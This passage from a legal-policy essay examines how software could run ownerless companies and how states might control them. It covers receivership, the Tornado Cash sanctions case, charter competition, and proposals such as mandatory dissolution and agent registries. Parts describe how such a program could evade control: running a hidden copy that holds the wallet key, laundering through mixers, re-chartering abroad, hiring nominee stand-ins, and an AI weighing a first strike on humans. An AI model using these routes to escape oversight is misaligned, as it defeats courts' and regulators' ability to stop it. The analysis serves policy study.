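The tenant would find it harder to get a receiver on her own. Section 18-805 of the Delaware Code lets any creditor apply, but only after somebody has filed a certificate of cancellation, and a program whose goal is to keep trading has no reason to file one. Section 18-803 lets the court take over the winding up of a dissolved company, but creditors cannot request this. She could instead enforce her judgment against particular assets, try to force Elm House into bankruptcy, or persuade the Attorney General to act.

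### Fines, forfeiture and sanctions

A court can convict and fine a company that has no humans. A fine normally costs the shareholders money, and they may replace the managers who caused it. In an ownerless company, a fine only reduces what the program can spend, unless the company can't pay everything it owes. In that case, the fine may reduce what the company's victims receive. If Elm House had $200,000, owed its tenants $200,000 and also owed a $200,000 fine that ranked equally with their claims, the tenants would get half of what they were due.

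Civil forfeiture suits an ownerless company better, because the government sues the property itself. The government must show that the property is connected to a crime, but it does not have to convict an owner. Elm House could hire a lawyer to contest the claim. If the company lost, the government could take a house or a bank balance without the program's cooperation, but it would need the key to take cryptocurrency.

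Sanctions, by contrast, forbid other people to deal with the target. The litigation over Tornado Cash tested how this works when the target is software. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency and lets them withdraw it to new wallets, which makes the money hard to trace. In 2020 its developers held an online ceremony, with more than 1,100 participants, that permanently removed everyone's ability to change at least 20 of these programs. North Korean hackers later used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the Treasury added Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its programs to the sanctions list.

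Six users sued and won on appeal. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that the unchangeable programs were not "property" under the sanctions statute, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The judge also noted that the programs had kept running under the sanctions, so the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (US Treasury's *Notice*, 2025). It presented the removal as discretionary (Mondaq's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*), which left open the possibility that it would impose the sanctions again. The trial court then declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it (Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*).

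Prosecutors had more success against the people who wrote the software. Unlock Blockchain reports that one developer, Alexey Pertsev, was sentenced to 64 months in prison in May 2024, and that prosecutors had charged two others in 2023. Dana would be in a similar position if she built a money-laundering program and then left it in charge of a company.

The appeal ruling does not protect Elm House's own assets, because a house, a bank balance and cryptocurrency in a wallet are all property. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where a DAO keeps some control over its network. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that where the law requires a DAO's programs to be changeable, as Wyoming's does, those programs may therefore remain open to sanctions.

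Elm House might also escape sanctions because the main statute covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A Delaware company with no owner and no foreign creditors may have no such property, whereas a Marshall Islands company would be easier to sanction.

### What a receiver could reach

Suppose Elm House has sold its house and moved its business online. The injured tenant has a judgment for $200,000, the Attorney General has persuaded the court to cancel the company's certificate, and a receiver has taken over. The company has $90,000 in a bank and a cloud computing contract with $6,000 of prepaid credit. It also has two wallets containing $150,000 in stablecoins and $90,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Only the program has the keys to the wallets.

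| Asset | Who can hand it over | What the receiver probably gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance, $90,000 | The bank | All of it, if the program has not already moved it |
| Cloud contract, $6,000 of credit | The cloud provider | Perhaps a refund, and a copy of the program and its data |
| Stablecoins, $150,000 | The issuer, if it can freeze and replace them | Possibly all of it |
| Ether, $90,000 | Whoever has the key | Nothing without the key |

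The bank account is the easiest asset to seize, provided the receiver acts before the program does. The registered agent forwards lawsuits to Elm House, so ordinary service would alert the program and give it time to empty the account. A careful lawyer would ask the court to freeze the account before Elm House received notice of the case.

The receiver can also instruct the cloud provider, since the contract belongs to the company. It would be better to have the provider suspend the machine and preserve its contents than delete the account. If the machine holds the only copy of a key, deleting the account would leave no one able to access the ether. An engineer can search the preserved contents for the key, which may be there in readable form, but the program may have encrypted it or stored it somewhere else.

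A court order can give the receiver the legal right to the ether, but the receiver cannot transfer it without the key. If a human manager refused to hand over the key, the judge could jail that person for contempt until they complied. If Elm House refuses, the judge can only fine it, and most of the money left to pay the fine is in the wallets that the receiver cannot open.

Stablecoins are less secure for the program because some issuers can freeze coins at a particular address, and may issue replacements if a court orders it. If the receiver collects only the bank balance and the cloud credit and spends $20,000 on costs, the tenant gets $76,000, or 38 per cent of her judgment. If the receiver also recovers the stablecoins, $226,000 remains after costs, enough to pay her in full and leave $26,000.

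Another copy of the program, with the key to the ether, might keep running at a different provider. A simple program costing $100 a month could run for 75 years on $90,000. A more capable AI system costing $3,000 a month would use up that money in two and a half years unless it earned more. The program could trade cryptocurrency and use it to pay people who accepted it, but it could no longer sue or sign a lease as Elm House.

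Every transfer on the blockchain is public, so the receiver could track the ether and ask an exchange to freeze any that arrived there. The program could make the ether harder to trace by sending it through a mixer such as Tornado Cash.

### Who gets what is left

Under Delaware's rules, the company pays creditors first and then members. It must also set money aside for claims likely to arise within ten years of dissolution. If $26,000 then remains and Elm House has no members, the statute names no one else to receive it. Dana, as a former member, could collect only a distribution the company already owed her.

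States that follow the Revised Uniform LLC Act instead give the surplus to people who own a "transferable interest", meaning a right to the company's payouts, whether or not they are members. Iowa Code's *Disposition of assets in winding up* is an example. Under the uniform act, a departing member normally keeps that right. If Dana had formed Elm House in Iowa and merely withdrawn, she might therefore receive the surplus of a company she thought had no owner. To prevent this, she would have to give up her right to the payouts as well.

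If no one has a claim, the money would probably go to a state under its rules on unclaimed or ownerless property. British law expressly gives a dissolved company's property to the Crown.

In Delaware, a founder can avoid that outcome by using the operating agreement to change who receives the surplus. Dana's agreement could name another company that runs the same program. In a cross-owned pair she would not need the clause, since Oak House, as the only member, would receive whatever was left after Elm House paid its creditors. A court that wanted to stop the program from using the money would have to act against both companies and, because each was entitled to the other's surplus, decide who should get it.

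### Whether the power to dissolve keeps humans in control

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon) argues that the off-switch for an AI that acts through a company is "already in place", because states have a discretionary power to dissolve companies. On this view, the state would have to justify overriding an AI's rights only if the AI had the fundamental rights of a human being.

This is mostly right about the law, though "discretionary" is too strong for Delaware, where the Attorney General must prove abuse or misuse to a court. But the state has reserved the power to alter or repeal its LLC act, so legislators could require every company to have a human owner and dissolve those that did not comply. An ownerless company would have little basis for claiming a right to exist.

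The opposing position is that an AI can keep operating after a court dissolves its company. Arbel and colleagues observe that AIs have no bodies and can "copy, split, merge, and swarm at will", and Hoel and Aguirre expect new companies to replace each one that a regulator closes. In the example, dissolution removed the company's name from the register but did not stop the second copy of the program or unlock the wallet that held the ether.

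These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Alexander and Simon are asking whether rights would obstruct a shutdown. They accept that switching off a system that resists could be difficult and dangerous even when no paperwork is necessary. They also distinguish an off-switch, which suspends and preserves an AI system, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. Dissolving a company does neither, because it does not act on the software. The receiver needed the cloud provider to suspend the program.

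The control that the state gains by dissolving a company therefore depends on what the company owns and does. Dissolution works well against a landlord, because the houses cannot move and the tenants can pay their rent to a receiver, but it works badly against a program that earns cryptocurrency and can rent computing power anywhere.

The timing of cancellation matters even against the landlord. While Elm House exists, it has a registered agent, a bank account and a name that a judge can put in an order. If the state cancels the company before anyone has frozen its assets, the program loses its legal form but may still control the money. The tenant would then have to pursue software with no address, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO, but this time there would be no token holders to sue.

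## Competition between jurisdictions to charter companies

Only Delaware can dissolve a Delaware company, but Elm House can move its registration to another jurisdiction. Bayern once remarked that legislatures that dislike ownerless companies can easily amend their LLC acts. LoPucki replies that an amendment in one place would achieve very little, because software needs only one permissive jurisdiction. He expects founders to charter new companies elsewhere and existing companies to move.

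Governments earn fees from chartering companies, so they compete for customers. LoPucki expects customers who dislike regulation to choose whichever government imposes the least, and he thinks this competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all".

The choice of charter matters because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a company's home jurisdiction governs relations among its owners and managers. That law also determines what the company must disclose, and courts often apply it when deciding whether to pierce the corporate veil. If an injured tenant in Ohio wanted to make Oak House pay Elm House's debts, Delaware law might determine whether she could.

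### How a company changes its home

LoPucki describes four ways to change the law that governs a company. None of them requires it to move its business.

| Method | What the company does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | Forms a new company elsewhere, transfers everything to it and dissolves | Possible tax, and some contracts are hard to transfer |
| Merger | Forms a new company elsewhere and merges into it | Both jurisdictions must allow it |
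| Conversion | Files to become a company of the new jurisdiction | Both jurisdictions must allow it |
| Dual domicile | Registers in Delaware or Nevada and also keeps its foreign charter | Only for companies from outside the United States |

In 2018 he surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that all but China and Japan let companies both enter and leave by at least one of the first three methods. Dual domicile would be useful to software that controls a company, because the company would already exist under American law if the foreign jurisdiction became hostile to it.

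A company keeps its debts when it moves to another jurisdiction. If it converts to a Delaware corporation, it is legally the same company as before, so a judgment against it still stands. Selling its assets to a new company may leave the debts with an empty seller, although courts sometimes treat such a sale as a merger and hold the buyer liable. The company must also follow the new jurisdiction's rules, so a memberless company that became a Delaware LLC would need to find a member.

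### From the Cayman Islands to Ohio and Germany

Suppose Dana forms Elm House as a Cayman foundation company, which may have no members, and the program running it is to rent out houses in Ohio and Germany.

Ohio would probably allow Elm House to register. American states generally require a foreign company to identify itself, appoint a local agent to receive lawsuits and pay fees similar to those of a local company. LoPucki finds that the requirements are the same for companies from other states and other countries. But registering would subject Elm House to the federal ownership-reporting rule, which now exempts American companies. The program could probably avoid this by having a Delaware LLC hold the houses.

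Some states impose their own rules on companies formed elsewhere. California, for example, applies parts of its corporate law to corporations based mainly there. LoPucki thinks this would hardly affect an algorithmic entity, because the rules concern matters like shareholder meetings and director elections, and the entity's shareholders and directors would be nominees anyway. He is probably right about the existing rules, but a state could try to require human control. Wyoming already refuses to register DAOs formed elsewhere.

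Elm House could have more difficulty in Germany. Under the real seat doctrine, which several European countries use, a company must incorporate where its centre of administration is, and courts may treat it as unincorporated if it does not. Merely owning a house in Germany would not put Elm House's centre of administration there, but running the whole business from Berlin might.

Two judgments of the European Court of Justice restrict this doctrine within the EU. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a British company that did no business in Britain, which let them avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. Denmark refused to register the company's branch. The court held that the refusal violated the company's freedom of establishment, meaning its right to set up business in another member state. It added that Denmark could still act against fraud.

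In *Überseering* (2002), a Dutch company sued a German builder over defective work. The German courts held that the company could not sue because it had moved its centre of administration to Germany without incorporating there. The European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to recognise the legal capacity the company had under Dutch law.

A Cayman company does not have these rights, but Elm House could acquire them by moving its charter to an EU country such as Cyprus or Malta, where another company could be its director. Or it could become a Delaware company and rely on a 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany, which LoPucki thinks probably gives American companies much the same rights. Moving its charter to Britain would no longer work, because Britain has left the EU.

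Recognition would not exempt Elm House from German tenancy law, German taxes or the EU's coming rules on ownership disclosure.

### Whether competition lowers standards

The aftermath of *Centros* supports LoPucki's argument. Many founders in Germany and other EU countries formed British companies to avoid minimum capital rules at home. In 2008 Germany introduced a version of the GmbH that a founder can form with one euro of capital. Minimum capital is one of the main safeguards in Delaware's draft for AI-run companies, so competition could weaken it too.

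American scholars have debated a similar process for half a century. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative dates the debate to an exchange between William Cary and Ralph Winter from 1974 to 1977. Cary argued that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders, which he called a race for the bottom. Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law, so states had to compete by offering good law. LoPucki acknowledges that most academics have since taken a favourable view of the competition, but he rejects that view.

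The evidence on whether a company's state of incorporation affects its share value is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth slightly more than similar companies elsewhere. In 2004, Guhan Subramanian reported that this advantage had disappeared after 1996 and that larger companies in his sample had never had it. *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, 2026) covers 47 announcements by companies proposing to change their state of incorporation. Their share prices fell by an average of 0.22 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.86 per cent. The standard error is therefore about 0.4 percentage points, so the true average could easily be zero, a small gain or a loss of about 1 per cent.

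These studies measure what happens to shareholders, so they are a poor guide to ownerless companies. Winter's argument depends on investors who can refuse to buy shares, and Elm House has no shares to sell. A bank might charge it more for a loan if its charter seemed risky, but a tenant is unlikely to look up the charter before signing a lease.

### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

Delaware has a strong financial reason to keep companies chartered there. In June, the state's official forecasters, DEFAC (2026), expected company taxes and related filing fees to bring in about $2.11 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, or 30 per cent of the state's $6.97 billion in net general revenue. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026) puts the incorporation industry's total contribution at close to $3 billion, including indirect sources such as unclaimed property and income taxes on legal services.

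Delaware's position came under pressure after one of its courts struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in January 2024. Tesla and SpaceX left, and Spotlight Delaware lists Dell, Coinbase and Dropbox among those that followed. Texas opened a specialised business court in September 2024 and has been revising its company law to attract more businesses, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

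Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* reports that Delaware lost a net 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, after gaining four in the previous two years. Its share of companies going public also fell, from over 80 per cent in 2022–2024 to just under 62 per cent in 2025, according to figures in *DExit* (2026). Nevada had nearly 17 per cent and Texas just under 4 per cent.

However, most of Delaware's customers are not public companies. Private companies provide about two-thirds of the state's chartering revenue, according to *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (2026), a post by the law professor Andrew Verstein on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts 74,716 new corporations in 2025, 28 per cent more than the year before. The law firm Foley & Lardner says the companies proposing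 to leave Delaware are mostly technology firms with a founder or other controlling shareholder.

Delaware's response supports LoPucki's argument better than the departures do. Verstein recounts that the legislature overturned a 2024 ruling that had limited shareholder agreements, and later much of the case law behind the Musk decision. So a state that depended on charter fees loosened its law when it feared losing customers. But those customers included some of the largest companies in the country. A single LLC paying Delaware's flat tax, which was $300 a year according to WHYY's *Delaware officials present updated corporate franchise numbers* in May, would not have that influence.

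### Whether AI-run companies could matter to a registry

It would take many AI-run companies to affect Delaware's budget. The state would need about 70,000 more LLCs paying $300 each to increase its charter revenue by 1 per cent, equal to 30 per cent of the 235,393 LLCs formed there in 2025. Under the draft's $1,000 annual tax on AI-run companies, it would need about 21,000.

Demand could reach this scale if businesses follow Crawford's advice and give each AI agent its own LLC. A million such companies would pay $300 million a year, or about 14 per cent of current charter revenue. A small country would need far fewer, since 10,000 charters at $1,000 each would bring in $10 million. Nobody appears to have a reliable count of existing AI-run companies.

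Nearly all of this demand would probably come from people who want to keep the profits. Few founders have a reason to give a company away to software, so a government gains little by courting ownerless companies. LoPucki's argument does not depend on governments courting them, because cross-ownership relies on the same flexible LLC statutes that ordinary customers use. Many of those customers value secrecy, so a registry that required every company to identify a human owner could lose much more business than ownerless companies bring in.

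President Milei wants Argentina to be the first country to let AI run a company (Lopez 2026, *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms*), but Argentina's bill still requires humans. Wyoming soon withdrew its permission for software to manage a company alone, and Delaware's draft is stricter than its ordinary LLC act.

Legislators who have considered software directly have tended to keep a human involved, so this record does not fit a simple race to the bottom. The most useful rules for an ownerless company are in older statutes that legislators wrote for companies with human owners. LoPucki's prediction could still come true if nobody amends those statutes.

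### Pressure from outside

Larger countries have often made small jurisdictions change their laws. Nauru, a Pacific island state, once licensed hundreds of banks that had no real offices. In 2002 the US Treasury moved to cut the country off from American banks over money laundering, and Nauru abolished its shell banks the next year. In 2018 the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands faced possible placement on the EU's tax blacklist and passed laws requiring companies in certain lines of business to have staff, spending or other real activity on the islands.

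A country that advertised charters for ownerless companies could expect similar treatment if those companies became known for crime. Its other customers might leave if they found it harder to open bank accounts, and the lost fees could easily exceed what the new charters earned. This weakens LoPucki's claim that one permissive jurisdiction is enough, at least when that jurisdiction is small and needs access to foreign banks.

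The United States is harder to pressure in this way. In 2018 LoPucki cited an estimate that a federal bill on ownership disclosure had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years later, so charter competition did not make reform impossible. But the Treasury has since exempted almost every American company from reporting, so the outcome is close to what LoPucki expected.

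LoPucki accepts that a host state can also seize property that a foreign company keeps within its borders, and can make the company obey local rules as a condition of doing business there. These powers do not depend on the charter, so Ohio can take Elm House's houses to pay a judgment even if the Cayman Islands would never dissolve the company. Like dissolution, they are much less effective against an online business.

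### Unsettled law on excluding foreign companies

No court appears to have decided whether an American state may refuse a company because no human owns it, if the company is lawful in its home state. States may set conditions for out-of-state companies, but generally may not discriminate against interstate commerce. According to LoPucki, Delaware's Supreme Court has held that the Constitution requires states to follow the internal affairs doctrine, and the US Supreme Court has come close to saying so without deciding the question. If Delaware's court is right, Ohio might be unable to impose its own ownership rule on a Delaware LLC.

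A rule about conduct would be easier to defend if it applied equally to local and foreign companies. Ohio might, for example, require every landlord to name a human who can order urgent repairs. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers raised most of the pigs in other states. That decision offers more support to a state that regulates what happens in its own market than to one that tries to regulate who owns a foreign company.

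European law is also uncertain here. *Centros* lets member states act against fraud, and *Überseering* leaves room for some restrictions that protect creditors, employees or tax authorities, but neither case involved a company without humans behind it. The EU treaty gives freedom of establishment to companies formed under a member state's law that have their registered office, central administration or main place of business in the EU. The treaty's wording favours Elm House because it does not mention human owners, but a court might still find the arrangement abusive.

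If no treaty right protects the company, German courts would also have to decide where software has its centre of administration. The program might run on servers in several countries and move between them overnight. A judge could instead look at where people carry out its decisions. If the company rents out houses, that would usually be near them.

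## Proposals to close the gap

Even if a state cannot keep foreign companies out, it can change its own company law and regulate its own market. Proposals range from a one-line amendment about companies without members to a national register of AI agents. Most would block one way of creating an ownerless company but leave another open.

### Mandatory dissolution

A legislature could make every company dissolve after 90 days without a member, even if its operating agreement provides otherwise. A state that follows the Revised Uniform LLC Act would need to add one entry to section 105(c), which lists the rules that an agreement may not change. Delaware would have to delete the words that let an agreement set its own period, because Dana could otherwise choose 500 years. Wyoming has had a stricter rule for DAOs since 2022, and Delaware's draft would impose one on AICs.

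The rule would do very little harm to ordinary companies. It could hurt a family business if the sole owner died and the heirs were still disputing the will three months later, so a sensible version would let a court extend the period. Law firms would also want an exemption for shelf companies that have never had a member.

Cross-ownership gets around the rule easily. If Dana makes Oak House the member of Elm House before she leaves, the 90 days never begin.

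### Circular ownership

Britain and Switzerland already restrict circular ownership, and an American state could write a similar rule for LLCs. It might read:

> A limited liability company may not be a member of an entity that controls it, directly or through other entities.

Elm House and Oak House could not then own each other, and adding a third company to the circle would not get around the ban. But if "controls" meant owning more than half, Dana could form four companies and have each belong in equal thirds to the other three. No company would control another, and no human would own any of them. A ban on all cross-holdings would cover the four companies, but it would also cover ordinary businesses that take small stakes in each other as part of a joint venture. Delaware would struggle to enforce either version, since LLCs don't report their members to the state.

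Dana could also put a purpose trust at the top of the chain instead of using a circle. To stop her, a legislature would have to require every chain of ownership to end in a human. That rule would outlaw companies owned by universities or charitable foundations, and the orphan companies that banks use for securitisation.

### State bans on AI personhood

State legislators have shown more interest in declaring that AI cannot be a person. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its statute, quoted in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

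The other two states are less clear. Liebman points out that North Dakota's 2023 law, which often appears in lists of bans, only defines "person" for interpreting other statutes. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a bill excluding AI from legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in late June, but the wiki's account is more specific and probably right. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and other bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

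These laws impose almost no burden on ordinary companies, because they do not change corporate personhood. For the same reason, they would probably not affect Elm House. In a zero-member LLC or a cross-owned pair, the company is the legal person and the program is its property. A foundation is a legal person whether or not its board pays attention, and a human owner who leaves everything to software does not need the state to treat the software as a person.

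Utah's ban on recognising AI personhood gives an opponent a slightly stronger argument. A tenant's lawyer could argue that a court enforcing Elm House's lease is in substance recognising the software as a person, though a judge could answer that the plaintiff is an LLC. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who sees a conflict between Idaho's ban and the personhood of AI-operated companies and wants Idaho to repeal the ban.

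The bills' history suggests that their sponsors were not thinking about companies. Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota's original bill would have denied personhood to corporations as well as AI, which would have severely disrupted ordinary business. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

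The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes closer to the problem. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), it would also bar them from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business. The program at Elm House owns nothing and holds no office, so it would not violate the bill if read literally. A judge more interested in substance might decide that the program leads the company because it makes every decision. Even then, Delaware law would normally determine who may run a Delaware LLC.

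The bill could trouble ordinary firms more than the other bans do. Its definition of AI, which the LessWrong post *ohio house bill 469* quotes, includes software that uses "rules-based logic" to simulate human problem-solving. An airline whose software sets every fare could reasonably be unsure whether that software holds a leadership position. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page listed the bill as in committee in April 2026. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the legislative session ends, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

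### A human with real control

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require that a human control each company. According to Markovic, that person would also have to answer for the company's conduct, and the rule would cover foreign companies that do business in the jurisdiction. Pagano's bill in Argentina has a similar aim, and Wyoming already requires human control of DAOs.

Bayern defends ownerless companies but supports part of this idea. He suggests that if companies help people hide assets or wrongdoing, the state could require each company to name responsible individuals when it registers, just as it already names a registered agent. These individuals would not necessarily run the company, but the authorities could find them and hold them to account.

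For most companies, naming a human would be easy because an owner or chief executive already has control. At $50 per identity check, the LLCs formed in Delaware in 2025 would have paid about $12 million in total. Personal liability would cost more, because someone who is liable for everything a company does will want insurance or higher pay. A volunteer might refuse to run a small charity on those terms.

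The rule might also forbid some harmless arrangements if it required the accountable human to have full legal capacity. Bayern describes an LLC whose operating agreement lets a disabled adult direct it by expressing wishes, even though that adult cannot make binding contracts alone. Under that requirement, someone else would need to take control of the LLC.

An ownerless company could get around the rule by paying a stand-in, a problem that Hoel and Aguirre do not resolve. The trade in nominee directors suggests that this is the rule's main weakness.

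A law could narrow the gap by defining control as something an inspector can test. It might require the named human to hold the bank login and the means to stop the program, and bar the company's owners from dismissing that person for using them. An inspector could then phone without warning and ask the person to shut the program down within an hour. Priya, who sees every large payment at Elm House Ltd, would pass. A nominee who signs papers for 1,200 companies would probably fail. Even a human who passed might never choose to stop the software.

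A limit on how many company posts one person can hold would raise the price of a stand-in. If one person could serve only ten companies, Neville Taylor would have needed about £26,700 from each to earn what more than 400 companies paid him. Software could recruit many part-time stand-ins instead, but each of them might go to the police.

### Registers of agents and stricter bank rules

Hoel and Aguirre also back a national registry that would give every AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, and tie it to a human supervisor. Arbel and colleagues propose a registry that would instead tie agents to companies with human owners. The burden of registration would depend on what counts as one agent. A business that runs thousands of short-lived copies a day could hardly register each one, so a single registration would have to cover the whole deployment.

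A register of AI agents would depend on banks and suppliers refusing to deal with unregistered agents, because these are harder to spot than a car without a number plate. An email from an unregistered agent looks like any other email, and people can download a capable model and run it on their own computers.

The register would also need a rule for departures. Suppose Dana registers the program at Elm House under her own name and then withdraws from the company. If she could delete her name, the register would add nothing. Keeping her answerable until another human accepts the entry would give her a reason not to leave the program unsupervised. However, she could still pay a stand-in to accept it, which is also a problem with the control rule.

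Hoel and Aguirre also propose a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read. This would help prosecutors who need a program's logs to prove intent. Most of the burden would fall on developers who train models to reason in less readable formats.

Another suggestion in Markovic's account is that the Financial Action Task Force update its standards so that banks turn these companies away. A bank that finds no human owner or controller may now record a senior managing official instead. The task force could keep that fallback for companies with many small shareholders and withdraw it from the rest. Charities and foundations have no owners either, so they would need an exemption, which Dana could try to use. A hired manager could also claim to control Elm House, and a business that runs on cryptocurrency might not need a bank. The task force depends on governments to adopt its standards, and the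 United States has just exempted its own companies from ownership reporting.

### Capital, insurance and liability

Some proposals aim to ensure that someone can pay for the harm a company does, regardless of who controls it. Delaware's draft would require AICs to hold a minimum amount of capital. If the minimum were $50,000 and the state extended it to all LLCs, those formed in 2025 alone would have had to set aside nearly $12 billion. Applying the rule only to AI-run companies would be much cheaper, but founders could then avoid it by denying that software was in charge. If the minimum were low, they could also divide a business among many companies.

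Compulsory insurance would tie up less money. Bayern thinks registration would be a convenient time to require it from companies whose activities and limited liability worry the state. An insurer might want to inspect Elm House's boiler before covering the company, which would give the company an outside supervisor even if it had no owner. But liability policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance would help the tenant injured by the boiler more than the house buyers whose seller hid wiring faults.

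In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca proposes putting more of the burden on developers. Suppose a defect in one model causes $5 million of harm through 100 rental companies, each with $5,000 in assets. The victims can collect $500,000 from the companies, and Zucca would have the developer bear nearly all of the remaining $4.5 million. If nobody can observe how careful the developer's safety work was, a court cannot reward that care, so Zucca thinks the developer should bear the full $5 million.

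Businesses that use AI would pay for this through higher prices. The rule also wouldn't help if the model's developer had no money or was beyond the court's reach, or if Dana used a simple program she wrote herself. Zucca's other remedy, adding up liability across companies under common control, would apply to companies without owners only if the law treated control by the same software as common control.

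California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm on its own. It removes only that defence, so it places little burden on a careful business. It helps claimants most against a developer or human owner who blames the software. A claimant would still have to show that Dana did something wrong before she left, and AB 316 does not give Elm House any money to pay damages. Because it is a California law, a tenant suing under Ohio law could not rely on it.

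### The remedies compared

The table shows how well each remedy addresses four ways of leaving software in charge. The foundation has a human board that approves whatever the software proposes. The last column covers a human owner who could intervene but never does.

| Remedy | Zero-member LLC | Cross-ownership | Foundation with a passive board | Human owner who never intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
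| Mandatory dissolution | Ends it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on circular ownership | No effect | Ends a simple pair, but a trust could replace it | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on AI personhood | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect |
| Human with real control | Forbids it unless a human takes control | Forbids it unless a human takes control | Board probably complies | Owner complies |
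| Agent registry | Effective only if the founder stays answerable until replaced | Same | Lists a board member | Lists the owner |
| Stricter bank rules | Make an account harder to get | Make an account harder to get | Little effect if foundations are exempt | Little effect |
| Capital or insurance | Helps victims | Helps victims | Helps victims | Helps victims |
| Developer liability | Helps victims of defects | Helps victims of defects | Helps victims of defects | Helps victims of defects |
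| AB 316 | Removes an excuse for the company and perhaps its founder | Same | Removes an excuse for the foundation | Removes an excuse for the company and perhaps its owner |

Mandatory dissolution and a ban on circular ownership would work better together, since each blocks the most obvious way around the other. Neither would affect entities whose board or owner is passive but can still intervene. A passive owner can still receive and obey a court order, which may be enough if the rule is meant to get judgments paid, but not if it is meant to ensure that a human notices problems such as dangerous wiring before houses are sold.

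### The case for waiting

Bayern thinks legislatures should deal with harms as they appear rather than restrict what companies can do in general. He calls the wish to return to fixed company forms, with particular people in particular roles, a kind of "casual formalism". A rule against clever structures would stop useful ones as well as harmful ones.

Bayern also expects judges to adapt old doctrines. Suppose somebody hacks the program at Elm House and it begins to sell houses for a dollar. Courts already interpret small companies' agreements in light of the owners' reasonable expectations, and a judge could hold that nobody intended the agreement to give effect to hacked outputs. If circumstances changed so much that the program's rules no longer made sense, a court could dissolve the company as it would a deadlocked one. Bayern concedes that the doctrine of reasonable expectations may not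 apply directly to a company with no identifiable owners. Either remedy would also require somebody to bring a case.

His approach suits harms that are visible and small enough to compensate. It works less well against software that has copied itself into several jurisdictions before anyone notices, the danger LoPucki stresses. It is also more persuasive as an argument against burdensome remedies than against light ones. For example, a state that made dissolution mandatory would lose little if the danger never materialised, because hardly any ordinary company needs to exist without members for years.

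The Regulatory Review considers the personhood bans premature because each one settles the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Giving the bans an expiry date would address much of this objection. The objection has little bearing on rules about who must own or control a company, because those rules don't depend on whether AI is conscious.

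### Why some rights might make humans safer

Salib and Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Markovic cites against the prohibitionists. They consider future AI systems that can pursue their own long-term goals, some of which conflict with human goals. They argue that humans and such systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

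In a hypothetical example, each side gets 3 if they leave each other alone. If one disables the other first, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than nothing. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. An AI that can enforce its contracts has a reason to trade with humans, and years of trade might raise the value of peace from 3 to 10 for each side. A side that attacked a peaceful partner would then gain 4 but give up the 10 from peace. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would do little by itself, because it would not create these gains from trade.

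The new payoffs do not guarantee peace. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. An AI powerful enough to take what it wants might also value a first strike at more than 4. Hoel objects that rights exist to free their holders from control, so granting them to AI systems means giving up some control over those systems.

An ownerless company already gives software something close to the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but their argument does not require one. The A-corp they designed with Yonathan Arbel has human owners. Their argument counts most directly against Ohio's bill, which would bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business. It also complicates the human-control rule. If the accountable human can empty the company's account at any time, the software has little to lose from conflict, but legally protecting the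 software's money from that human also limits what the human can do in an emergency.
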